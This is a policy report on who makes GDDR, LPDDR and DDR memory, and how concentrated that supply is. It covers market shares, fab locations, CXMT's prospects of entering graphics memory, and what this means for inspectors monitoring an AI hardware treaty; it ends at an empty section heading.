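The speeds come from TrendForce's *Micron Enters 3GB GDDR7 Race* (2026). They may overstate Samsung's lead, because they describe each company's fastest product, and a maker may sell little of it. Khan reported in *Samsung Officially Starts Mass Producing 24 Gb GDDR7 Memory Chips* that Samsung began mass production of its 3 GB chip at 28 Gb/s while customers were still testing its 32 and 36 Gb/s versions. A few months later, in April 2026, Micron was likewise mass-producing its 28 Gb/s version and sampling a 32 Gb/s one.

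Graphics cards do not yet use the higher speeds. TrendForce noted that NVIDIA runs the memory of its RTX 5080 at about 30 Gb/s and that of the more expensive RTX 5090 at 28. On a 512-bit bus, 28 Gb/s gives 1,792 GB/s, the same bandwidth as the workstation version of the RTX PRO 6000. Samsung's fastest chips would raise this to 2,720 GB/s, but only with a processor whose memory controller could keep up. A cheat copying an existing card could use the ordinary 28 Gb/s chips from Samsung or Micron, so the difference in top speed is no reason for inspectors to concentrate on one maker.

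When Samsung announced the first 3 GB chip, it named data centres and AI workstations as markets, along with graphics cards, games consoles and self-driving cars. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, it listed the chip alongside large server modules as a high-value product whose sales it wanted to expand, according to TweakTown's *Samsung readying mass production of next-gen HBM4 memory in 2026*.

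Micron has moved the same way, at the expense of gamers. Murtaza (2026) reported in *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7* that the company stopped making both of its 2 GB GDDR7 chips only months after increasing their production. Uko (2026), in *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs*, described this as a switch to the more profitable 3 GB chips for AI, and added that Samsung and SK Hynix already led the market for 2 GB chips.

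The 2 GB chip now has two main suppliers, although no company has left GDDR7. This matters little to inspectors, who must watch all three firms for the 3 GB version. The change in demand matters more, because if makers sell more GDDR7 for declared AI cards and less for games, a larger share of output goes to buyers who would already have to register their hardware under a treaty.

### Market shares

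No research firm appears to publish a breakdown of GDDR sales by maker. Counterpoint publishes one for all DRAM and another for HBM. Analysts have less reason to produce one for GDDR, which is a smaller business and attracts fewer investors.

Estimates of the GDDR market's size are rough. Mordor Intelligence's *GDDR Memory* estimates the market at $15.8 billion in 2025 and forecasts $17.4 billion for 2026, a rise of 10%. The 2026 forecast is almost certainly too low. By the third quarter of 2026, the average price per bit of DRAM was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. GDDR is made on the same kind of production line as other DRAM, so its makers would not have kept selling it at nearly the old price. Mordor's breakdown by type also stops at GDDR6X, so it has no separate figure for the current generation.

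Forecasts for the whole DRAM market have been further off. In its prospectus, CXMT cited an estimate by the research firm Omdia that world DRAM sales would reach $204.5 billion in 2029. Sales nearly reached that amount in a single quarter of 2026.

Even without the missing shares, the HHI for GDDR must be at least 3,333, because there are only three suppliers and the index is lowest when each has a third of the market. GDDR is therefore more concentrated than DRAM as a whole, which had an HHI of about 2,810. The largest GDDR supplier must have at least a third of the market, so a treaty that left it out would miss at least a third of world output.

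To conclude more, inspectors would need to know which company is the largest GDDR supplier, and the figures for other memory types suggest different answers. Lapedus, citing Counterpoint, reports in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that SK Hynix had 57% of HBM sales in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. The next table applies that split to GDDR, alongside the three companies' split of all DRAM sales a year later.

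| Maker outside the treaty | GDDR unmonitored if shares match all DRAM | GDDR unmonitored if shares match HBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 43% | 22% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 57% |
| Micron | 24% | 21% |

Neither split is a good guess for GDDR. Samsung has called itself the technological leader in graphics memory, and Uko's report puts Micron behind both Korean companies in 2 GB GDDR7. Yet Micron alone supplied GDDR6X, which NVIDIA used in its more expensive cards for two generations, so it must have had a substantial share in the early 2020s. The suppliers' ranking may well have changed between card generations.

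Memory makers' market shares can change quickly. SK Hynix's share of all DRAM revenue fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later, GamesBeat reported from Counterpoint's figures, and rose to 29% the next quarter. An estimate of how much GDDR a treaty covers could be wrong within months, so inspectors would need regular updates, which the makers' declarations would supply. Before a treaty exists, negotiators cannot say how much GDDR it would miss if one maker's government refused to sign.

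### Where the chips come from

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do not routinely disclose which of their DRAM fabs make GDDR, but the locations of their DRAM fabs are public.

| Maker | Main DRAM sites | Public information about GDDR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Fab not disclosed |
| SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea; Wuxi, China | Fab not disclosed |
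| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung and Taoyuan, Taiwan; Manassas, United States | First GDDR7 made on the 1-beta process; fab not disclosed |

The three suppliers have nine main sites under five governments. Several of these sites contain more than one fab, and inspectors would have no short list of GDDR fabs to start from.

Micron probably made its early GDDR7 in Hiroshima, Taiwan or both. It made the first samples on 1-beta, its most advanced process in volume production at the time, according to its press release *美光正式送樣次世代繪圖記憶體，賦能使用者創新遊戲體驗與AI應用* (2024). Micron had introduced 1-beta in Hiroshima and also used it in Taiwan. It has also used 1-beta for LPDDR5X, DDR5 and HBM, so a building that runs the process could make GDDR but doesn't necessarily do so.

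Wuxi is the only site in the table on the Chinese mainland, and SK Hynix makes a large part of its DRAM there. American export controls have kept the most advanced lithography machines out of the fab, so it is a more likely place to make older products, possibly including GDDR6. Both Korean companies are now upgrading their Chinese factories for advanced memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories*. Samsung built its main Chinese fab, at Xi'an, to make flash memory, so the upgrades affect DRAM mainly at Wuxi. If SK Hynix makes GDDR there, South Korea's signature on a treaty would not be enough to let inspectors in.

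GDDR chips may also pass through China for packaging. Samsung packages and tests memory in Suzhou, and Micron does so in Xi'an. Neither company discloses how much GDDR, if any, it packages there. A die made in Pyeongtaek or Hiroshima could therefore become a finished chip in China, perhaps out of the inspectors' reach, before a card maker buys it.

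## Who makes LPDDR and DDR

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also the largest makers of LPDDR and DDR, but CXMT is a serious competitor that sells the fast generations of both. The Taiwanese company Nanya has been developing its own fast versions. The LPDDR and DDR useful in AI hardware therefore come from four makers, or five if Nanya has begun production, compared with three for GDDR. Many more companies make older DRAM, which is too slow to be much use for AI.

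### Makers by generation

CXMT's prospectus compares the company's products with those of Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Nanya as of 30 June 2025, starting with DDR4. The table below updates the comparison to late 2026 and adds DDR3 and LPDDR6.

| Generation | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron | CXMT | Nanya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDR3 | Left in 2024 | Left in 2024 | Cut back | Absent | In production |
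| DDR4 | Winding down | Winding down | Winding down | Own products stopped in late 2024 | In production |
| DDR5 | In production | In production | In production | In production | In development in mid-2025 |
| LPDDR4X | In production | In production | In production | In production | In production |
| LPDDR5X | In production | In production | In production | In production | In development in mid-2025 |
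| LPDDR6 | In development | Shipments planned for late 2026 | Unclear | In production | None known |

The leading manufacturers are retreating from DDR3 and DDR4, according to a draft listing document that a Chinese memory designer filed in Hong Kong in 2026. The document includes market research by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

Almost every phone and computer uses DDR or LPDDR memory, yet DDR5 and LPDDR5X have only one more confirmed maker than GDDR, and possibly a second. Inspectors who already monitored the three leaders for HBM and GDDR would have to add CXMT's fabs in Hefei and Beijing and visit its contractors. CXMT does most of its own testing, but other companies do all its packaging and most of its module assembly.

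It is less clear whether Nanya makes the newer types. CXMT's comparison listed Nanya's DDR5 and smaller LPDDR5 packages as still in development, and showed no plans for larger LPDDR5 packages. CXMT relied on company websites, published reports and consultants, so it may have missed recent progress. Nanya can afford to catch up. Its revenue rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $4.2 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). But high prices also make it less urgent to move on from older products. Nanya's president, Lee Pei-ing, expected prices and margins to keep rising in the fourth quarter because the market was still severely undersupplied, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nanya Technology expects DRAM prices, margins to rise in Q4* (2026).

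TrendForce, whose ranking Evertiq reports, still describes Nanya as focused on mature products. Nanya probably sells little DDR5, if any. Its share of world DRAM revenue is only about 2%, so it would be a small supplier even if every chip it sold were DDR5 or LPDDR5X.

CXMT matters far more, partly because its chips are good enough to replace those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in an AI accelerator. Its LPDDR5X reaches 10.667 Gb/s per pin, as fast as the memory those three companies sell for flagship phones, according to Yicai.

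CXMT is slightly behind the three leaders in DDR5. Liu reports in *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production* that the chips CXMT unveiled in November 2025 run at up to 8 Gb/s per pin, but the largest holds 24 Gb, while the leaders have 32 Gb chips. The lower capacity affects space more than speed, since a server needs 32 of CXMT's chips for 96 GB of memory, compared with 24 of the leaders' chips. Chinese module makers are already building server memory with Chinese DDR5. One of them, Powev, had a 64 GB server module ready for bulk supply by May 2026.

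The Chinese company CXMT seems to have been the first to bring LPDDR6 to market. When it announced mass production in September, no other maker had publicly confirmed volume production. According to TrendForce, SK Hynix had finished developing its version and planned to ship it before the end of the year, while Samsung had shown a chip in January but had not given a date for mass production. So for at least a few months, the newest LPDDR memory seems not to have come from the three leading makers.

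But the lead may not mean much. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) notes that CXMT has not said how many LPDDR6 chips it makes or what share of them work. A single expensive folding phone does not need many. The leaders may also have been in no hurry. The Next Web's *CXMT is nearing LPDDR6 production* reports that LPDDR6 should cost about 20% more than LPDDR5X and that Samsung was reportedly reconsidering whether to put it in its next flagship phone.

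CXMT's LPDDR6 chip would suit an accelerator. It runs at up to 12.8 Gb/s per pin, though only at 10.667 Gb/s in the Xiaomi phone. CXMT says the chip's peak bandwidth is 60% higher than LPDDR5X's. Its pins are 20% faster, and the rest of the gain comes from the wider channels in the LPDDR6 standard.

### CXMT's share of the market

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue more than doubled in a year. The table shows estimates from three research firms.

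| Quarter | Counterpoint | Omdia | TrendForce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4% | 4.0% | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5% | – | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | – | 7.7% | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8% | – | 7.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10% | – | 9.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9% | – | – |

Counterpoint's figures come from TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) and 박. Omdia's come from CXMT's prospectus and 王's *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026). Where two firms cover the same quarter, their figures differ by at most half a percentage point.

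CXMT reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, according to 박, or about $17.3 billion at the exchange rate implied by its July share offering. That is 9.0% of TrendForce's $192.6 billion total for all DRAM, which matches Counterpoint's estimate of CXMT's share.

The gain came from the three leaders, whose combined share fell from 94% to 87% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, attributes this partly to the leaders' decision to put more capacity and research into HBM, which left room for others.

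Higher prices also explain part of it. CXMT's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its half-year results, reports revenue of 150.3 billion yuan, almost ten times that of the first half of 2025, and a profit of 77.6 billion yuan, compared with a loss of 2.3 billion a year earlier. CXMT's output cannot have grown nearly that much, because its fabs were already running at about 95% of capacity in early 2025 and new ones take years to build.

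Higher prices benefited all makers, but probably CXMT more than most. It used to sell at a discount, but Yicai reports that its chips now cost the same as equivalent SK Hynix chips or a few percent less. CXMT also sells mainly ordinary DRAM, whose contract prices drove the market's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of chips sold has therefore probably risen less than its share of revenue.

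CXMT earns much more from LPDDR than from DDR. LPDDR brought in 82.7% of its main business revenue in 2024, about 70% in the first half of 2025 and 66% in 2025 as a whole, while DDR's share rose from 13.3% to about 28% and then 32%. CXMT earned 4.2 billion yuan from DDR in the first half of 2025, more than the 3.2 billion it had earned in all of 2024. The company is trying to win server customers, who use mostly DDR5, and an industry insider in Shenzhen told Yicai that an AI server business there had replaced many of its purchases from Micron with CXMT chips.

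These figures give a rough estimate of how much LPDDR and DDR a treaty would miss if it did not cover CXMT. If the 2025 split still held in the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's LPDDR made up about 6% of world DRAM revenue and its DDR about 3%. LPDDR's share of the DRAM market is less certain. Mobile devices used about 35% of all DRAM by capacity in 2024, according to Omdia figures in the prospectus, but servers have taken a larger share since then. CXMT has about 18% of the LPDDR market if LPDDR now makes up a third of world DRAM revenue, and about 24% if it makes up a quarter. If DDR makes up half of that revenue, CXMT has about 6% of the DDR market.

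Coverage without CXMT would therefore be about 80% for LPDDR and 94% for DDR. The lower coverage of LPDDR is inconvenient because it is a more promising substitute for HBM than ordinary DDR, and Intel and Qualcomm have built their accelerators around it.

Most of CXMT's chips stay in China. Sales outside the mainland and Hong Kong brought in only 3% of its revenue in 2025. CXMT holds more than 30% of China's LPDDR market, The Next Web reports, and a supply-chain source told Yicai that its memory was in over 30% of non-Huawei Android phones sold there. The source expected the figure to approach 50% soon. A treaty violator in Europe or the Middle East would find CXMT's chips harder to buy than these market shares suggest, although some chips sold in Hong Kong, a trading hub, may be resold elsewhere.

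CXMT's capacity is reportedly booked until the end of 2027, according to TrendForce. This would delay a private company in China that tried to buy memory in violation of a treaty, but probably not the Chinese government, which could ask CXMT to serve it first. State-owned investors are among CXMT's largest shareholders, and three of them together held 28% of its shares at the end of June 2026, shortly before the company went public.

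### Makers of older DRAM

Frost & Sullivan ranks twelve companies in what it calls niche DRAM, meaning DDR4 chips of 8 Gb (1 GB) or less, DDR3 and anything older. These chips go into televisions, routers, cars, factory equipment and smart meters. In 2025 they brought in 68.6 billion yuan, or 7% of all DRAM revenue, and made up about 9% of the capacity sold.

The listing document gives each company's founding year, headquarters and products instead of its name. These details clearly identify eight of the companies.

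| Company | Owns DRAM fabs | Share of older-DRAM revenue, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | Yes | 29.9% |
| SK Hynix | Yes | 20.6% |
| Micron | Yes | 15.3% |
| Nanya | Yes | 10.4% |
| Winbond | Yes | 8.6% |
| GigaDevice | No | 2.2% |
| Ingenic | No | 2.1% |
| Fujian Jinhua | Yes | 2.0% |
| Four other design firms | No | 5.2% together |

The HHI for this market is about 1,750, much lower than the 2,810 for DRAM as a whole. In 2025 a treaty covering only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have applied to about 66% of older DRAM, and the figure has probably fallen since. The three companies began to cut their DDR4 output at the end of 2024 to make more DDR5 and HBM, and smaller companies are taking over their customers. In the third quarter of 2026, total DRAM revenue rose 24.5% over the previous quarter, while Winbond's rose 49% and Nanya's 60%.

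Frost & Sullivan forecasts a shortage of older DRAM worth 57.8 billion yuan in 2026, about 70% of that year's expected market. The shortage would be that large only if the leading makers left this market almost completely. The company that paid for the research also benefits from the forecast, because it was raising money to sell older DRAM. It is still believable that the large makers are leaving, since they also dropped DDR2 and DDR3 once PCs and phones no longer needed them. As a generation ages, the large makers stop producing it and the number of suppliers grows. The same will probably happen to DDR5 eventually.

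The growing list is not much of a problem for a treaty on AI, because old chips are poorly suited to AI. A DDR4 chip has at most 16 data lines, each running at up to 3.2 Gb/s under the JEDEC standard, so matching the 1,536 GB/s that twelve GDDR7 chips provide would take at least 240 DDR4 chips, or about 360 DDR3 chips. The largest chips in this market also hold only 1 GB, so it would take 96 of them to match the 96 GB that NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 gets from 32 GDDR7 chips.

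All five companies in the first table make LPDDR4X. Reaching the same bandwidth would take about 90 LPDDR4X chips, compared with 36 LPDDR5X chips. That would be awkward but plausible for a state with no better choice, particularly if it spread the chips over several slower processors.

A treaty could therefore exempt DDR3 and the smaller DDR4 chips. Inspectors would then have little need to monitor Winbond, Fujian Jinhua or the design firms, but they would still have to monitor Nanya because of its work on DDR5.

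### Why design firms are not separate sources

Half of the twelve companies in the ranking have no fab. They design chips, pay other companies to make the wafers, and usually pay contractors to do the packaging and testing. Only the fab owners make DRAM, so counting all twelve as sources would count some chips twice.

GigaDevice, a Beijing company, sells DRAM, flash memory and microcontrollers under its own name. It is one of CXMT's main customers and owns 1.8% of the company, and Zhu Yiming chairs both firms. CXMT makes wafers to order for other firms, so GigaDevice's DRAM very probably comes from CXMT's fabs. If GigaDevice joined a monitoring scheme and CXMT did not, inspectors would learn what GigaDevice had bought but not how much CXMT had made. If CXMT joined, its records would also cover GigaDevice's wafers.

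Wafers account for 70% to 80% of the cost of a DRAM chip, according to Frost & Sullivan. Design firms usually stay with a few fabs for years, because each chip design has to fit the fab's manufacturing process. A design firm that wanted to move production away from monitored fabs would have to adapt its chip to a new process, and few other fabs could make the chip.

The ranking also leaves out some companies that inspectors would have to include. PSMC, another Taiwanese company, is missing, although it owns fabs and makes DRAM both under its own name and for others. Its own DRAM brought in $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq. CXMT is missing because it stopped selling its own DDR4 in late 2024. For fab owners, the ranking counts only own-brand sales, so Fujian Jinhua's 2% excludes any chips it makes for other companies. Adding PSMC and CXMT gives eight fab owners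 across all types of DRAM, fewer than the twelve companies in the ranking.

Design firms would still have to report to inspectors, but as buyers of wafers. A fab's records show that it shipped wafers to a design firm, and only the design firm knows who bought the finished chips. Some design firms also sell tested bare dies, which their customers build into products. These dies never get a package with a maker's mark, so an inspector who opened the finished product would find it harder to tell where the memory came from.

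Module brands are buyers as well. Powev makes one line of DDR5 modules entirely from Chinese components, and another Chinese brand, Comay, uses CXMT dies, according to Liu.

### Other Chinese makers

Fujian Jinhua has also mass-produced DRAM, according to the Hong Kong ranking, although Liu notes that CXMT is widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have done so. Jinhua, founded in 2016 like CXMT, has its own fab and sold about 1.4 billion yuan of older DRAM in 2025. In October 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from American chipmaking equipment, and prosecutors then charged it with stealing trade secrets from Micron. A federal judge acquitted the company in 2024. Its recovery shows that export controls can delay a DRAM maker for years without stopping it from producing older chips. Nothing in the listing document suggests that Jinhua makes DDR5 or LPDDR5X.

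YMTC, the largest Chinese maker of flash memory, could become a more important entrant. According to press reports in 2025, it was preparing to make DRAM. It already runs large fabs in Wuhan and has long experience making memory, but flash cells work differently, and DRAM would require new equipment and a new process. It is unclear whether YMTC has DRAM customers yet.

Revenue figures give a rough upper limit on how much any of these companies can be selling. Subtracting the revenue of Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC's own brand from TrendForce's total for the third quarter of 2026 leaves about $18.8 billion. CXMT's accounts cover about $17.3 billion of that. Jinhua, YMTC and the smaller suppliers would have to share the remaining $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the market. TrendForce may not count every small Chinese company, and wafers made for the state might never appear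 in sales figures.

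## Whether a fourth firm could start making GDDR

CXMT could probably make GDDR6 within one or two years of deciding to, and GDDR7 within two to four. So far it has had little reason to try, because it already earns a great deal of money from phone and server memory. Monitoring the three existing makers could change that, since a state that wanted graphics memory that inspectors didn't track would have a motive to fund a fourth. The closest precedent is HBM, which also came from three firms. The United States used that concentration to restrict exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese firms have spent the two years since trying to make their own.

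### What GDDR shares with other DRAM

A fab makes GDDR in much the same way as DDR or LPDDR, with the same cells and most of the same several hundred manufacturing steps. To switch from one type to another, a maker needs a new design, new masks and some process adjustments, but it keeps its building and nearly all its machines. CXMT therefore already has the most expensive part of a GDDR business, the fab. A new DRAM fab costs more than $10 billion, according to CXMT's prospectus.

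GDDR differs from other DRAM mainly in the circuits around the memory cells, which receive commands and send data. Graphics cards with GDDR6 started at 14 Gb/s per pin in 2018, and cards with GDDR7 run at 28 Gb/s or more. At these speeds a signal blurs as it crosses a few centimetres of circuit board, so each bit runs into the next. The chip needs strong, fast transistors to send a clean signal, and receivers that estimate and subtract what remains of earlier bits, a technique called equalisation.

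GDDR7 is harder still because it uses three voltage levels where GDDR6 uses two. Two successive signals have nine possible combinations, and eight are enough to carry three bits, so each signal carries one and a half bits on average. A pin that delivers 32 Gb/s therefore sends about 21 billion signals a second instead of 32 billion. But within the same voltage range, the gap between neighbouring levels is half as large, so noise that would not matter to a two-level receiver can cause errors. Each signal also lasts only about 47 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), half as long as in the fastest LPDDR5X.

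### CXMT's manufacturing process

CXMT calls each generation of its manufacturing technology a platform. Its prospectus lists a first, a third and a fourth, and mentions skipping generations to catch up. The fifth was still in research in mid-2025. On 20 September 2026 CXMT announced that the fifth platform was in mass production, the state-run Global Times reported in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026).

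The rest of the industry names its generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) equates CXMT's fourth platform with 1z and its fifth with 1a, which the leading manufacturers began using in 2021. That puts CXMT more than five years behind in process technology, but GDDR does not need the newest process. Samsung's first GDDR6 came out in 2018, before 1z existed, and Micron made its first GDDR7 on 1-beta (1b), only one generation after 1a.

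For its fifth platform, CXMT reports a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres, which is half the distance between one strip of transistors in the cell array and the next. CXMT cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses an older lithography machine that prints lines about 96 nm apart. The fab coats the sides of these lines with a thin film and then removes the original lines, leaving two lines in place of each one. Doing this twice reduces the spacing from 96 to 48 to 24 nm, and half of 24 is roughly the figure CXMT announced. This method, called quadruple patterning, adds many steps, each of which can spoil the wafer.

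TechNode's *CXMT announces mass production of fifth-generation DRAM platform* (2026) adds that each wafer on the fifth platform holds at least 50% more dies than one on the fourth. CXMT did not announce how many wafers it runs or what share of the dies work. Three months earlier, Wang and colleagues had expected most of CXMT's 2026 output to come from the fourth platform and yields to be lower on the fifth. Even in mass production, the fifth platform may therefore still make up a small part of CXMT's total output.

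The change in CXMT's fifth platform that matters most for graphics memory is the use of high-k metal gates in the transistors around the cells. A transistor's gate controls the current from across a thin insulating layer, which leaks if it is too thin. A "high-k" insulator gives the gate the same control with a thicker layer, so the transistor can switch faster without wasting as much power. Samsung first used such transistors in DRAM for its GDDR6. A CXMT team that started designing GDDR today would have comparable transistors, though CXMT has so far announced only LPDDR5X chips on this platform.

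CXMT also plans to sell DDR5 server modules with a new memory cell by the end of 2026, according to TechNode's *CXMT plans next-generation DDR5 server memory using denser DRAM architecture* (2026). The cell's area is four times the square of the smallest feature size, instead of the usual six, so it is a third smaller. If the plan works, it will reduce CXMT's disadvantage in density but won't increase pin speed.

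### Pins, testing and approval

CXMT's LPDDR5X runs at 10.667 Gb/s per pin and its LPDDR6 at up to 12.8 Gb/s. Its DDR5 is sold at 8 Gb/s but has reached 8.8 Gb/s on an AMD platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's memory-making champion smashes DDR5-8800 barrier on AMD platform*. CXMT already uses equalisation in its DDR5 and LPDDR5X receivers. Early GDDR6 ran only slightly faster than CXMT's LPDDR6, at 14 Gb/s, but GDDR has to drive a longer path across a board, while phone memory usually sits on top of the processor or right beside it. This makes the step to GDDR harder than the small difference in speed implies.

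CXMT is much further from making GDDR7. It would have to more than double its pin speed and develop circuits for three-level signaling, and it has no publicly known three-level chip. The leading firms also needed practice with multilevel signaling; Micron, for example, sold GDDR6X, which uses four levels, for about four years before GDDR7.

A maker also has to test its chips at full speed, or at least find out which ones would fail. Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne supply most of the world's memory testers, and Japan and the United States both restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. A chip can test part of itself by feeding its own output back into its inputs, which reduces the need for the fastest testers, but this method is less good at finding faults that appear only when the chip exchanges data with a processor.

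The last hurdle is finding customers. At the end of CXMT's development process, customers test samples while the company fixes faults and raises its yield, and then it decides whether to start volume production. For GDDR, the main customers are graphics chip designers, whose memory controllers need settings for each maker's parts. NVIDIA and AMD dominate that market, and as American companies they would face political objections to a Chinese supplier. That leaves smaller Chinese designers such as Moore Threads as potential customers.

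A secret state project could skip much of this by designing its own accelerator around whatever memory it could get, running the memory's pins at low speed and throwing away the chips that failed. A government could accept a yield that would ruin a company in a competitive market. Suppose about 800 GDDR6 dies of 2 GB fit on a wafer and only a quarter of them work. A thousand wafers would then provide 200,000 good chips, enough for 6,250 cards with 32 chips each. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so a thousand wafers would take about 0.3% of one month's capacity.

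### Lack of demand

For GDDR6, I would put the absence of a Chinese maker down mostly to demand.

Ordinary DRAM is so profitable that a new product has to be very attractive to justify using wafers on it. CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals', Wang and colleagues estimate, yet it earned a gross margin above 70% in the first quarter of 2026. GDDR dies are larger than DDR dies of the same capacity because the fast circuits take up space, so a wafer of GDDR would yield fewer bits to sell.

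CXMT's own LPDDR6 also leaves a Chinese company designing an AI accelerator with little reason to ask CXMT for GDDR6. Its peak bandwidth is 60% higher than that of LPDDR5X, or about 68 GB/s per chip. A GDDR6 chip provides 56 GB/s at 14 Gb/s and 64 GB/s at 16 Gb/s. Reaching 1,536 GB/s would take about 23 of the LPDDR6 chips or 28 of the slower GDDR6 chips. An LPDDR6 design needs more data lines to the processor, but LPDDR packages also hold several times as much as a 2 GB GDDR6 chip.

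A GDDR7 chip running at 28 Gb/s per pin provides 112 GB/s of bandwidth, and no chip CXMT makes comes close to that. The company lacks both customers for GDDR7 and the circuits it requires.

CXMT's prospectus does not mention GDDR, but this does not prove that the company has no GDDR project. Wang and colleagues point out that the prospectus does not mention HBM either, although they estimate that CXMT was already devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to it at the end of 2025. A small GDDR project could also have been left out. However, CXMT had a stronger motive to keep quiet about HBM than about commercial GDDR, because the United States restricts HBM.

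### How long earlier entrants took

CXMT's record with other types of memory gives one estimate. For the leaders, the table shows when the first of them started shipping.

| Memory | Leaders | CXMT | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDR4 | 2014 | September 2019 | 5 years |
| LPDDR5 | 2019 | Late 2023 | 4 years |
| DDR5 | 2020 | Late 2024 | 4 years |
| LPDDR5X | 2022 | By mid-2025 | 3 years |
| LPDDR6 | Planned for late 2026 | Around September 2026 | None |

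If CXMT followed the same pattern with GDDR7, which came out in 2024, it would start selling GDDR7 in 2027 or 2028. That may be too early, because each LPDDR generation built on the one before, while CXMT has never made graphics memory. The last row also overstates CXMT's progress, because its LPDDR6 announcement covered only one phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT beats Western chipmakers to announcement of LPDDR6 mass production*.

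The companies that entered GDDR5 late did so much faster, but through acquisitions. Elpida announced a 2 Gb GDDR5 chip, running at up to 7 Gb/s per pin, in June 2010, ten months after it acquired Qimonda's graphics designs. Its Munich team of about 50 people had done this work before and had their own high-speed test equipment. Micron then got the business by buying Elpida. Samsung and Hynix had made earlier generations of graphics memory. Nobody entered GDDR5 by developing it alone from ordinary DRAM, which is what CXMT would have to do unless it hired a team.

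CXMT also has a connection to Qimonda. Besides the patent licence, Wang and colleagues report that CXMT executives said the company obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also recruited Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in DRAM development at Qimonda and its parent companies. The documents and Kuesters helped CXMT with the memory cell, particularly with burying in a trench the wire that switches the cell's transistor, which makes the cell smaller. Kuesters specialised in the cell's capacitor, not in fast pins. Even if the documents include graphics designs, those designs are for chips from 2008 that ran at less than half the speed of CXMT's current LPDDR.

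Hiring experienced engineers could help CXMT more than documents would. South Korean prosecutors have accused former Samsung employees of passing its technology to CXMT, which has reportedly employed dozens of Korean engineers, according to Wang and colleagues. A team the size of Elpida's in Munich would be about 1% of CXMT's 4,653 research staff in mid-2025, so CXMT could easily afford one and nobody would notice it in the accounts. CXMT could plausibly produce its first GDDR6 samples within a year with such a team, but two years seems more likely without one. For GDDR7, less than two years is hard to believe because of the three-level circuits and the testing.

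### What happened after the United States controlled HBM

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which is the bandwidth of a stack divided by its area. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from about 121 square millimetres, a density of 6.8. A GDDR7 chip at 32 Gb/s delivers 128 GB/s from a package of about 170 square millimetres, a density below 1, so a test of this kind would not catch graphics memory. Slower HBM can qualify for an exception, and Wang and colleagues summarise the effect as a ban on HBM2E and anything better. The rule also applies to Samsung and SK Hynix, because the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

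Two years later, CXMT is still not a volume supplier. Mujtaba, relaying a ZDNet Korea report in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, writes that the company pushed its planned HBM3 launch from the first half of 2026 to the second. An industry source in that report thought mass production was unlikely within the year. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die stacks reliably, and suspected that it might skip HBM3 for the faster HBM3E.

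Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Reuters at the end of October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers of AI chips and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips met their specification, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could begin in 2027. Risk production means making wafers before the process is fully proven.

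HBM yields are also relevant to GDDR. In Wang and colleagues' model of an eight-die HBM3 stack, 35% of the dies on the wafer work and 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for a total yield of about 25%. Perfect stacking would raise the total only to 35%. Most of the loss therefore comes from making large, demanding dies, although Wang and colleagues describe stacking as the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM. They partly blame the die losses on the performance that HBM requires. GDDR needs no stacking, so CXMT would avoid the stacking losses, but it would still have some of the trouble with fast dies.

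Other Chinese companies have made less progress with the dies than with the packaging. Mujtaba reports that JCET, a packaging firm, showed an HBM3E design with 960 GB/s per stack at the Semicon China trade fair in 2026. However, JCET makes no DRAM.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the supplier, and that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Huawei might be using small batches from a Chinese fab, or foreign dies that reached it despite the controls. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that does not follow the JEDEC standard. An unidentified supplier is worse for an inspector than a known fourth maker, because the inspector does not know which factory to ask for access to.

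The three-firm position in HBM has lasted two years as a control on large-scale supply, but it is already weakening for buyers that need only small amounts and do not mind the price.

### Whether the control brought entry forward

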